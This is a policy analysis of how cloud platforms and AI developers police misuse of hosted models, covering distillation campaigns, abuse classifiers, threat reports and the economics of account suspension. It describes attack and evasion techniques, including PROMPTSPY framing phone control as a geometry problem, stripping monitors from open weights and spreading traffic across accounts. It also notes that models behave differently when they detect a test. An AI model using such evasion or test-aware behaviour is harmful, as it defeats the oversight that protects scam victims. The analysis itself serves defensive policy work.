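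A cloud company could usually read the memory of a machine it rents out, because a processor normally works on unencrypted data. Contracts and internal rules forbid this in most circumstances. Encrypting data while it is in use, often called confidential computing, adds a technical barrier. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the platform's administrators and management software can read only encrypted data. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which the customer can check before sending confidential data. This is known as attestation.

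Encrypting a rented machine's memory makes little difference to routine monitoring, since platforms do not ordinarily read rented machines. It matters more in an investigation, because a platform with a court order might otherwise copy the memory and find prompts there. If the memory is encrypted, investigators have to rely on bills and traffic records, much as Microsoft relied on its business records in the Israeli military case. Hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, but extortion groups can rent the same machines.

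### Abuse detection on SageMaker

AWS monitors some models that customers deploy themselves. Customers can use its Nova Forge service to build customised versions of Nova, Amazon's own family of models, and run them on SageMaker, a service for training and deploying models. AWS's undated *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* says that AWS may run classifiers on users' inputs and the model's outputs. The classifiers assign each item a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS looks for repeated violations in the results.

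AWS says its staff cannot read the prompts and answers and that SageMaker does not store them. As on Bedrock, AWS may ask the customer about a possible violation and then suspend access. It may also charge for a job that failed because the model's answer broke the rules.

This makes false alarms hard to clear, as it does for Azure customers exempt from human review. A customer could offer its own logs, but a dishonest one could edit them first.

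Whether other developers could require the same depends mainly on who controls the weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret can refuse to let a cloud platform offer the model without a classifier. Anthropic already applies its safety terms to Covered Models on every cloud. Attestation could make a classifier requirement workable even with encrypted memory. The developer would release the weights only to a machine that proves it is running an approved monitor, and the monitor would report flags without revealing the text.

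None of this works for published weights. A licence can require monitoring, but anyone with the files can delete the monitor, and the developer would probably never find out. Cloud platforms could still switch on detection by default for open models that customers deploy from their catalogues. Microsoft, for example, leaves customers to connect its filter to managed compute themselves. Default detection would catch careless customers and some thieves, but the scammer could avoid it by renting a bare machine and downloading the same model.

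### One operation, several records

Even a platform that can read the prompts may see only part of the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. The affiliate, who also used Claude, used ten machines rented from AWS to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Anthropic had the prompts. AWS could have seen the machines and their downloads, but those might have belonged to a security researcher.

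Dividing the work among clouds, like spreading it over stolen accounts, can also keep each account below the threshold for an investigation. If one platform bans the customer, the next starts with no record of that customer's activity.

### How Chinese labs copied Claude

The best-documented case of divided activity is a series of campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately. Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude without permission, and does not sell access to it in China.

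Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a small company's chatbot might handle in a day. The prompts could look ordinary too, such as a typical one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic noticed the pattern because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

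Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts had common payment methods and synchronised traffic. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their platforms.

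Resellers spread the campaign's traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, so a ban in one place did not stop the copying. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to cloud providers, but it does not name the clouds involved, say how many accounts were on them or report what the providers did. In February, AWS was still promising that model developers could not see Bedrock prompts, so AWS would have had to detect any copying there itself.

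The disclosure did not end the campaigns. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September report gave larger figures:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
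| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | None |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This is why Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before it bans the accounts.

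Some people's prompts reached Claude without their choosing it, because Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Anthropic could see this surveillance, which Moonshot would otherwise have had to police, but the requests came through an account that did not belong to the user.

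The company making these accusations competes with the companies it accuses. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the main accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, though some of their evidence may come from the same developers that made the accusations.

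The agencies' account differs from Anthropic's on one point. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5. Two days later, Anthropic mentioned only one copying case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other sources, or Moonshot may have reached Fable by a route that Anthropic did not watch closely.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that, because of new methods, copiers were collecting around 90 to 99 percent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that this figure counts reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, so copiers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. Unlike account bans, defences that hide the reasoning work even when nobody has identified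 the customer as a copier.

### What companies tell one another

Companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are the three cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates its voluntary sharing agreement to March 28, 2025, and the Forum's executive director told Congress in June 2026 that every member had joined the agreement (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

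According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026), members can share information about model weaknesses, dangerous capabilities, and threats, including possible culprits and technical signs of an attack. They have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect copying of their models.

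The agreement appears to help much less against the bank scammer. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them, and the Forum emphasises weapons and serious cyberattacks. A scammer who pays for an account and asks for polite text messages fits neither description well. The Forum also does not mention a shared list of banned customers.

The Forum's membership is another limit. Just Security, a publication on national-security law, points out that SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not belong. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want companies to compare activity across developers, clouds and services that offer many models through one address. They warn that some copying operations automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one,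 so a warning that takes a week to reach the next company would arrive too late.

### Competition and privacy

Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers, so American competition law limits what they can agree on. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break that law. FDD (2026), a think tank, notes that this assurance did not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and argues that the omission makes AI companies cautious. An account's volume of use is both useful evidence of copying and business information about a customer.

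General guidance has also become scarcer. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), the two agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026. Lawfare suggests that Congress could create a legal exemption for safety work, modelled on the one for cybersecurity information. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill.

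An exemption calls for caution. ProMarket warns that a defensive alliance of AI companies could become a front for a cartel, and recommends an existing procedure in which the Justice Department reviews a proposed collaboration in advance. A shared blacklist would be especially risky. If all three clouds refused a start-up because one had flagged it by mistake, the start-up would have few alternatives, and a company that sells competing software would have helped exclude it. Companies could reduce this danger by sharing the evidence, such as a payment card's fingerprint or the wording of repeated prompts, and deciding separately what to do about it.

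Privacy promises and data protection law limit the evidence of misuse that companies can share. Microsoft tells customers that OpenAI does not receive their prompts, so it cannot simply forward a suspicious conversation to OpenAI. Names and internet addresses can be personal data under European law, which accepts fraud prevention as a reason to process them, but only as far as necessary. AWS reserves the right to share anonymised classifier results from SageMaker. These results could show that a type of abuse is growing, but they would not help Google recognise a customer that AWS had banned.

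### Moving to models with fewer safeguards

Zhipu's behaviour in 2026 is direct evidence that stricter policing moves some misuse elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Both were hosted models, so whoever hosted them could still watch the requests.

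Two cases from 2025 show that open-weight models can do some of this work. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on victims' computers. It reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have cut off its access. In August, the security firm ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model without a hosted service. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it shows that the method works but is little evidence of how many criminals use it.

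Nobody has a good count of the misuse that has moved to downloaded models. Anthropic's September report covers spies, extortionists and fraudsters who kept using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, although they could have downloaded a model instead. People also steal and resell access to hosted models on a large scale, which suggests that many find free downloadable ones a poor substitute. But criminals who switched successfully would be missing from Anthropic's report.

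The cost of switching depends on the task. The bank scammer's 8-billion-weight model fits on a good gaming computer and writes adequate text messages. An extortion group that wants a much stronger model might need one with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that model would take up 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the group would pay $39 an hour, or about $28,000 for a month of continuous use. Some groups could afford that, but they would also need someone to keep the system running. If they rented the chips from a cloud platform, the platform would have a name and a payment record, and could easily notice such a large machine.

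Delay matters most when defenders can use it. If a hosted model can find a flaw in hospital software in January and an open-weight model can do the same in July, the software's maker has six months to find and fix the flaw first. For this reason, Meserole argues for giving defenders the new capabilities early. The benefit is smaller for a hospital that installs updates a year late, and no comparable fix exists for customers who believe a well-written scam.

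Copying shortens the delay. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. If the new model's developer publishes the weights, criminals can run it without a platform monitoring its use. The drop in copying that Anthropic reported in October could slow this, but the Chinese companies still have the exchanges they collected before then.

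## What the published enforcement reports show

Cloud platforms and model developers regularly publish reports on the misuse of their products. The reports contain some very large numbers and some detailed cases, but few of the numbers are about hosted models, and the companies choose which cases to describe. The reports are therefore limited evidence of how many abusive customers a platform catches or misses.

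### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) takes its main figures on incidents from the company's Security Response Center, which investigates problems with Microsoft products. The centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The most common subjects were malicious use, weapons of mass destruction and command injection, in which an attacker tricks software into running the attacker's commands.

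Microsoft also breaks down cases by impact. It classed 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", and could not reproduce another 4.5%, so about 40% did not lead to a confirmed problem. Harm caused by AI made up 13%, or about 80 cases in a year if the breakdown covers the 600 or so escalated cases.

These figures mostly describe flaws in Microsoft's products, not customers who break its rules. The total includes a new jailbreak that a researcher reports, but not the bank scammer, who has no reason to report anything. Microsoft does not say alongside these figures how many customers it suspended.

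Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, an annual review of computer crime, has much bigger numbers. In the 2025 edition, Microsoft reported stopping $4 billion in attempted fraud, which Microsoft (2026) dates to the year from April 2024 to April 2025, and blocking 1.6 million fake or automated sign-ups an hour. That rate would come to about 14 billion sign-ups a year, more than the number of people alive, so the figure counts attempts, most of them presumably by software that tries again after each failure. The sign-up figure covers Microsoft's services in general, and Microsoft does not say how many of the sign-ups were for AI models.

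Microsoft (2026) warns on the page for the 2026 edition of its report that attackers now steal "AI serving capacity". The page's headline figures cover phishing, data theft and similar crimes, but do not include the number of AI customers that Microsoft has suspended.

### Case studies from Google and Anthropic

Google publishes case studies more often. Google Threat Intelligence Group released its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2025, with new editions in February, May, September and November 2026. The May 2026 edition draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated, activity on Gemini and the group's own research. In it, Google says that it disables malicious accounts on Gemini but doesn't give a number.

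Some of the cases did not involve Google's models. In the most striking one, criminals had code that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to bypass two-factor authentication. Google is confident they wrote it with AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but does not believe they used Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack. This work was valuable, but it doesn't show how well Google polices its own customers.

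Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This selection can skew the picture of how common each kind of misuse is. In the table of contents, influence operations, such as political propaganda, take up 40 pages, and scams and fraud take up four. Scams are probably much more common than that suggests, but routine ones don't make interesting case studies.

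Apart from Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable, none of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. This may be partly because their safeguards worked, but Fable 5 was also available for only about two of the nine months the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026).

Anthropic names the model families that people misused, but its overview does not distinguish misuse on its own service from misuse on cloud platforms. Anthropic could have found cases on Microsoft Foundry on its own, but it would usually have needed AWS to tell it about cases on Bedrock.

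The table sets these sources side by side, together with AWS's description of abuse detection on Bedrock.

| Source | Period | What it counts | How the company found the misuse | Action | Is use of hosted models separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026 | 2025 | Over 11,000 submissions; over 600 AI cases | Reports to its response centre, and its own discoveries | Changes to safeguards; no number of suspensions with these figures | No |
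| Microsoft, Digital Defense Report 2025 | April 2024 to April 2025 for fraud | $4 billion in fraud; 1.6 million sign-ups an hour | Not given with the figures | Blocked | No |
| Google, May 2026 | Since February 2026 | Selected cases, no total | Mandiant's investigations, Gemini activity, research | Accounts disabled, no number | No |
| Google, September 2026, as reported by Mitchell | Since May 2026 | Selected cases; over 100 million prompts in some copying campaigns | Partly Mandiant's investigations | Accounts and other assets disabled, no number | No, but one case is in a customer's cloud |
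| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Selected cases in seven areas | Work of its threat intelligence team | Activity disrupted; authorities and other companies sometimes told | Not in the overview |
| AWS, Bedrock abuse detection | None | Nothing | Automated detection | May block, report or suspend | Covers only Bedrock |

### Three cases on Google's services

PROMPTSPY is a malicious program for Android phones that ESET first identified. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it uses a hosted model to operate the victim's phone:

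1. The program reads the layout of the screen, including the position of each button.
2. It sends the layout and a goal to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through the Gemini API.
3. The prompt gives the model a harmless role and presents the task as a geometry problem.
4. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the coordinates for it.
5. The program carries out the action as if the phone's owner had touched the screen.

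A single request of this kind would look much like one from a legitimate app that helps people with poor eyesight use their phones. ESET's discovery of the malware gave Google evidence that the prompts alone might not have provided. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware, and found no copies in its app store. Google does not give the date or the number of victims. The operators can send infected phones a new Gemini key without reinstalling the malware, so they could resume as soon as they had another key.

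In another case, APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Gemini to help write software for managing a large number of devices. Google noticed that the code sent traffic through three devices in a row. An ordinary privacy VPN usually uses one. The code also listed home routers and mobile Wi-Fi units as supported devices. Google concluded that the group was probably building a relay network to hide where its attacks came from. A reviewer could reach that conclusion only by reading the code. Google does not say which Gemini service the group used or what it did about the accounts.

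*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the third case, drawing on the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). An intruder got into a customer's cloud environment with an access token that had been exposed on GitHub. The intruder switched on enterprise AI services, installed tools for reaching models, rented machines and asked for a higher limit on graphics chips. That last request gave the platform a good opportunity to notice the intrusion. When a customer has just started using AI and immediately wants many more chips, the platform could phone the customer before agreeing.

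Google disabled accounts and other assets in several of the campaigns it described in September. Mitchell does not report whether this case was one of them, how long the intruder had access or what the company had to pay.

Lawsuits tend to produce fuller records, because a company has to provide the court with dates, evidence and defendants. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is the best example involving a hosted model, with a seized website and four named people. In June 2026, Google took legal action against Outsider Enterprise, a Chinese network it accuses of using Gemini in an international scam, according to Ubergizmo's *Google Gemini AI Exploited In Massive International Cybercrime Scam* (2026). But companies sue very few of the people they ban, so these cases are even less typical than the ones in threat reports.

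### Why the figures do not give a success rate

A platform's success rate is its recall counted in customers instead of requests, which is the share of abusive customers it caught. Calculating it requires knowing how many the platform missed, but the published reports give at best the number caught. A platform that caught 600 abusive customers would have a success rate of 86% if it missed 100, and 9% if it missed 6,000.

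The reports also count different things. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft sued ten people. It also published an email to its lawyers whose sender claimed that one service for reaching stolen accounts had more than 3,500 users. The same operation could therefore appear in a report as one case, ten defendants or thousands of users. Mitchell reports that some campaigns to copy Google's models involved more than 100 million prompts. A company that counted prompts would seem to face a far bigger problem than one that counted campaigns.

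Counts of banned accounts don't show how many people were banned, because one person can lose many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group trying to use a free program that opens paid AI accounts and cancels them immediately. The program is supposed to get past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks without human help. If such a program opened 50 accounts a day and the platform banned every one, the platform would report 18,250 bans a year for a single group that never stopped working.

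Reports of child sexual abuse material need the same care. In its description of abuse detection on Bedrock, AWS gives no total for its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A total would depend heavily on how AWS searched. If it scanned twice as many images, it would probably file more reports, even if customers' behavior didn't change. One customer could account for hundreds of reports. The check AWS describes covers images, so the total would not include written material.

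Trends over time are also hard to interpret. If a platform bans 20% fewer accounts than last year, abusers may have given up or become better at hiding, or the platform may have moved staff to other work.

### The platform with more bans

A count of bans can be badly misleading. For example, two hypothetical platforms, Northcloud and Southcloud, each start the year with 1,000 abusive customers.

Northcloud catches 600 of the customers who misuse its models. It doesn't compare new accounts with banned ones, so each of the 600 opens nine more accounts, and Northcloud closes all ten. It also bans 2,000 honest customers by mistake. Southcloud catches 900 misusers and recognises most of them when they try to return. Only 90 open a second account, which it also closes. It bans 50 honest customers.

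| | Northcloud | Southcloud |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive customers caught | 600 | 900 |
| Abusive customers never caught | 400 | 100 |
| Abusive accounts banned | 6,000 | 990 |
| Honest customers banned | 2,000 | 50 |
| Bans in the annual report | 8,000 | 1,040 |
| Average life of a banned abusive account | 10 days | 20 days |
| Total days of abuse | 206,000 | 56,300 |

Southcloud has about a quarter as much abuse in total as Northcloud and bans one-fortieth as many honest customers, even though Northcloud can report nearly eight times as many bans and says it acts twice as fast. The 400 abusive customers Northcloud never catches are active all year, which adds up to 146,000 days of abuse, and the ones it catches add another 60,000 days by coming back.

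Neither platform could complete the table from its own records, because it would not know about the customers it never caught. Northcloud could still count its repeat offenders and its mistakes if it looked for them.

### Why companies hold details back

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft did not name the celebrities in the images, to protect their privacy. It left the images and prompts out of its court filings so they would not spread further. It also withheld the identities of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

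Platforms can also reasonably worry about teaching criminals how detection works, for example by revealing how many flags trigger a review. Even a count of cases can alert suspects. If a platform reports one open investigation into the copying of its models while it is still watching a network of accounts to find out who runs them, the people doing the copying may guess that they are being investigated.

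None of this justifies withholding every total. The number of accounts a platform suspended in the first half of the year does not identify a victim or reveal a threshold, and a fraudster whose account was closed already knows it. A platform can also leave out open investigations, publish six months late and combine categories that contain only a few cases.

### What a useful report would contain

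A useful report would cover a fixed period, perhaps six months, and count hosted models separately from consumer chatbots. The platform would first state how many accounts were active, how many it reviewed and how many of those it confirmed as abusive. If it reviewed 5,000 accounts and confirmed 1,000 as abusive, 20% of its reviews found abuse. It would also estimate how many people or organisations were behind those 1,000 accounts, using the links it already looks for between accounts.

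The report should state whether people or a language model confirmed the cases. Microsoft reports that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in tests where one AI system judges another's output. If a model confirmed most of the cases, people should check a random sample, and the platform should publish how often they disagreed with the model.

Time to action needs a clear starting point. A platform could measure from the first abusive request, from the first flag or from the moment a reviewer confirmed the abuse, though measuring from confirmation would make almost any platform look fast. The first abusive request is the best choice because it shows how long the abuse lasted, although staff have to search past records to find it. The platform should give the figure in hours, since attacks can move quickly. In one that Mitchell describes, intruders went from breaking into a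 cloud account to stealing passwords on a large scale in less than six hours. The platform should also report how long the slowest tenth of cases took, since a few long-running cases can do most of the damage.

Appeals are the simplest check on mistakes, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose a platform suspends 8,000 accounts, 100 customers appeal and 20 win. The platform could say it reversed only 0.25% of its suspensions, while a critic could say that 20% of the decisions it reviewed were wrong. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some honest customers never appeal and some guilty ones do. The platform should publish the number of suspensions, appeals and successful appeals, and ask someone outside the enforcement team to review a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed.

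The report should also state the share of traffic that is exempt from human review or storage. If 40% of requests come from exempt customers and the platform catches 90% of the abuse in the rest, it could be catching as little as 54% overall. The real figure would probably be higher, since platforms choose exempt customers carefully and software still checks many of their requests. But readers cannot judge this without knowing the exempt share.

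A platform can also estimate how many abusive accounts it missed by using tips from banks, police and security firms. Suppose they report 60 accounts that turn out to be abusive, and the platform had already caught 45 of them, or 75%. If it caught 300 abusive accounts on its own and the same rate applies to all abusive accounts, there were about 400 and it missed about 100.

This method assumes that the accounts outsiders notice are as easy for the platform to detect as the others, which is often untrue. Victims notice a bank scam quickly, but the messages a classifier checks may all be polite, so if most tips were about scams, the platform would look worse at detecting misuse than it is. Victims rarely notice when someone copies a model, so tips would provide little evidence of how well the platform detects copying. Separate estimates for each kind of abuse would help, though some would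 rest on very few tips.

Outside tests would fill part of that gap. A platform could let independent testers open ordinary accounts and carry out agreed kinds of misuse, without telling the staff who handle flags. The testers would use other accounts for honest work that looks suspicious, such as training employees to spot phishing. They would then publish how many abusive accounts the platform caught, how quickly it caught them, and how many honest accounts it suspended.

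The tests would have to be fairly large. A platform that caught 18 of 20 test accounts would score 90%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The accounts would also need a believable history. Microsoft reports that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, so a model reviewing flags might treat an obvious test account differently from a real customer.

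Microsoft already has some of the partners it would need to test whether it notices and suspends abusive customers. It worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on the most severe ones. Its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute cover attempts to get round the safeguards on its models and systems, so this testing would be a natural extension.

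Publishing test results matters as much as running the tests. Microsoft's report says a manual review of more than 2,000 pictures from one of its image models found "a very small number" that were potentially harmful, which could mean two or 40.

Companies would also need shared definitions, or each would choose the ones that made it look best. The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme coordinated by the OECD, could provide them. Its second version came out in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations have promised to file reports under it. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google used the framework to agree on what counts as an account, a confirmed case and a successful appeal, a bank could at least compare their answers.

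## Why a cloud company enforces, and why it may not

Policing customers costs a cloud company money, annoys some honest customers and drives away some paying ones. It also prevents losses, but many of those would have fallen on people who have never dealt with the company. How hard a platform looks for misuse probably depends on how much it loses by policing and how much it would itself lose from the misuse.

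### What misuse costs the platform

Unpaid bills are the most direct cost. If a fraudster signs up with a stolen card, the card's owner will probably dispute the charge, and the platform may have to return the money after it has already provided the computing. If a thief uses a stolen key, the platform can bill the account holder but may later cancel the charge. Platforms therefore have a good financial reason to catch people who don't pay. But the bank scammer who pays 50 cents for 200 text messages costs the platform almost nothing.

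Bad publicity can do a company more harm. Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of Azure found no breach of its terms, and the company disabled the services only after The Guardian published its report. But publicity puts pressure on a company only if people learn that it was involved, and nothing in a scam text shows which model wrote it or which cloud ran the model.

Developers can also demand enforcement in their contracts. In June, AWS accepted Anthropic's demand for access to prompts on Bedrock and announced the new models within minutes of their release, which Securosis attributes to a fear of looking left behind. AWS weakened one of its selling points to get the models, which is good evidence of a developer's power. A developer with a less popular model would probably have to accept the platform's terms.

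Governments give a cloud company reasons both to enforce its rules and not to. A platform that sells to public agencies has reason to keep people who attack those agencies off its service. But a government can also be the customer that breaks the rules, and a defence ministry is a much bigger customer to lose than a travel agency. Heim and colleagues add that government oversight of cloud customers could make it harder for American companies to sell to public bodies abroad.

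### What enforcement costs

When Microsoft announced Claude's general availability in Foundry, it advertised zero data retention for sensitive work. It also told customers that spending on Claude would count towards their existing Azure spending commitments. Both offers help sell the model but complicate enforcement. Reviewers cannot examine prompts that were not kept, and a customer with a large commitment might argue that a suspension releases it from paying the rest.

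Large customers can also get rules changed. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes Anthropic's decision to pressure from enterprises. OpenAI had already announced its own alternative, so unhappy customers could have switched.

Reviewing flags is expensive when most of them are wrong. If each review in the earlier example of 10 million requests cost $1, the platform would spend about $10,000 to find 90 abusive requests, or $112 for each. A mistaken suspension can cost far more. If Railway had left Google for good after Google suspended it in error, Google would have lost about $24 million a year in revenue.

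The best evidence of how a company weighs such costs comes from advertising. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a Pulitzer Prizes collection of articles, draws on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook. According to these documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers who fell below that threshold more for their ads. It blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

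Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Its spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit and that the company fights fraud aggressively.

A cloud platform earns too little from the bank scammer to be tempted in the same way. The comparison fits better for a reseller or a company copying a model, since either might spend millions of dollars.

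### Platforms that own part of the developer

Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, whose models they sell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over several years, however much computing it uses.

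These investments give the platforms a reason to police some kinds of misuse. If copying reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion, Amazon's stake would lose about $146 million. Amazon has no similar financial interest in protecting people from scam texts.

The investments also give both companies a reason to want customers to use Claude more, because Anthropic's growth raises the value of their shares. As Fortune (2026) explained in April, the companies can report such increases as profit without receiving any cash from Anthropic. Suspending one customer would not visibly change the value of a stake that large, but a strict policy that drove away many customers might.

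Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but cannot vote to loosen its rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and Lichtenberg confirms that both companies' shares are of this kind. Their influence is commercial. From January to September 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and the platforms keep a fee on those sales. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once.

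Amazon and Google have a further conflict of interest because their own models, Nova and Gemini, compete with Claude. Either company could gain by policing Claude more strictly than its own models. There is no published evidence that they do this, but an outsider could not easily tell if they did.

Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing.

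### When suspension pays

A simple rule shows how these pressures affect a decision. Suppose the probability that an account is abusive is *p*. Suspending an innocent customer loses the platform revenue *R*, and suspending an abusive one prevents a loss *L*. Suspension pays on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

These numbers are illustrative. If *R* is $500,000 and *L* is $1 million, the threshold is 500,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or one third. But if the platform bears only a quarter of the harm, it counts a loss of $250,000, and the threshold rises to two thirds.

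| Situation | Revenue at risk | Loss the platform counts | It suspends when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bears all the harm | $500,000 | $1 million | 33% |
| Platform bears a quarter of the harm | $500,000 | $250,000 | 67% |
| The same, but the customer is small | $5,000 | $250,000 | 2% |
| The same, but with a large customer and $100 million of harm | $500,000 | $25 million | 2% |

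The third row may help explain why small customers get less patience than large ones, as they did at Meta. The fourth shows why a platform would suspend a customer before asking questions when the possible harm is extreme.

The rule also shows why platforms usually write to customers first. Suppose an account has an even chance of being abusive, and the platform bears a quarter of the harm. Since 50% is below the threshold of 67%, the platform would leave the account alone, at an average cost of $125,000. Suppose instead that it emails the customer first, and that 90% of honest customers but only 20% of abusive ones can give a convincing explanation. A convincing answer lowers the probability of abuse to 18%, while an unconvincing answer or silence raises it to 89%. If the platform suspends the account only when the answer is unconvincing or absent, its mistakes cost $50,000 on average. Emailing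 first therefore saves $75,000, minus any harm an abusive customer does to the platform while it waits for a reply.

The other three-quarters of the harm falls on outsiders, such as people who lose their savings after receiving a scam text. They don't know which cloud was involved and have no contract with it, so they cannot charge it for their losses. At a 50% chance of abuse, leaving the account open would cost everyone combined an average of $500,000, while suspending it would cost $250,000. The platform leaves it open because it bears so little of the harm.

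But platforms can also undercount the harm to honest customers, because a mistakenly suspended company may lose far more than it was paying the platform. If that company's loss were $1.5 million, a rule that counted everybody's losses would put the threshold back at 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds. Platforms that ignore harm to outsiders may therefore suspend too few accounts of some kinds and too many of others.

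The formula assumes that an abusive customer's own payments don't matter to the platform. If the abuser also pays $500,000, suspension loses that revenue whether or not the customer is guilty. Suspension then saves the platform money only when *p* is above *R* ÷ *L*. With a counted loss of $250,000, *p* would have to be above 200%, so suspension would never save money. A platform in that position would need a contract, a law or fear of publicity to make it act.

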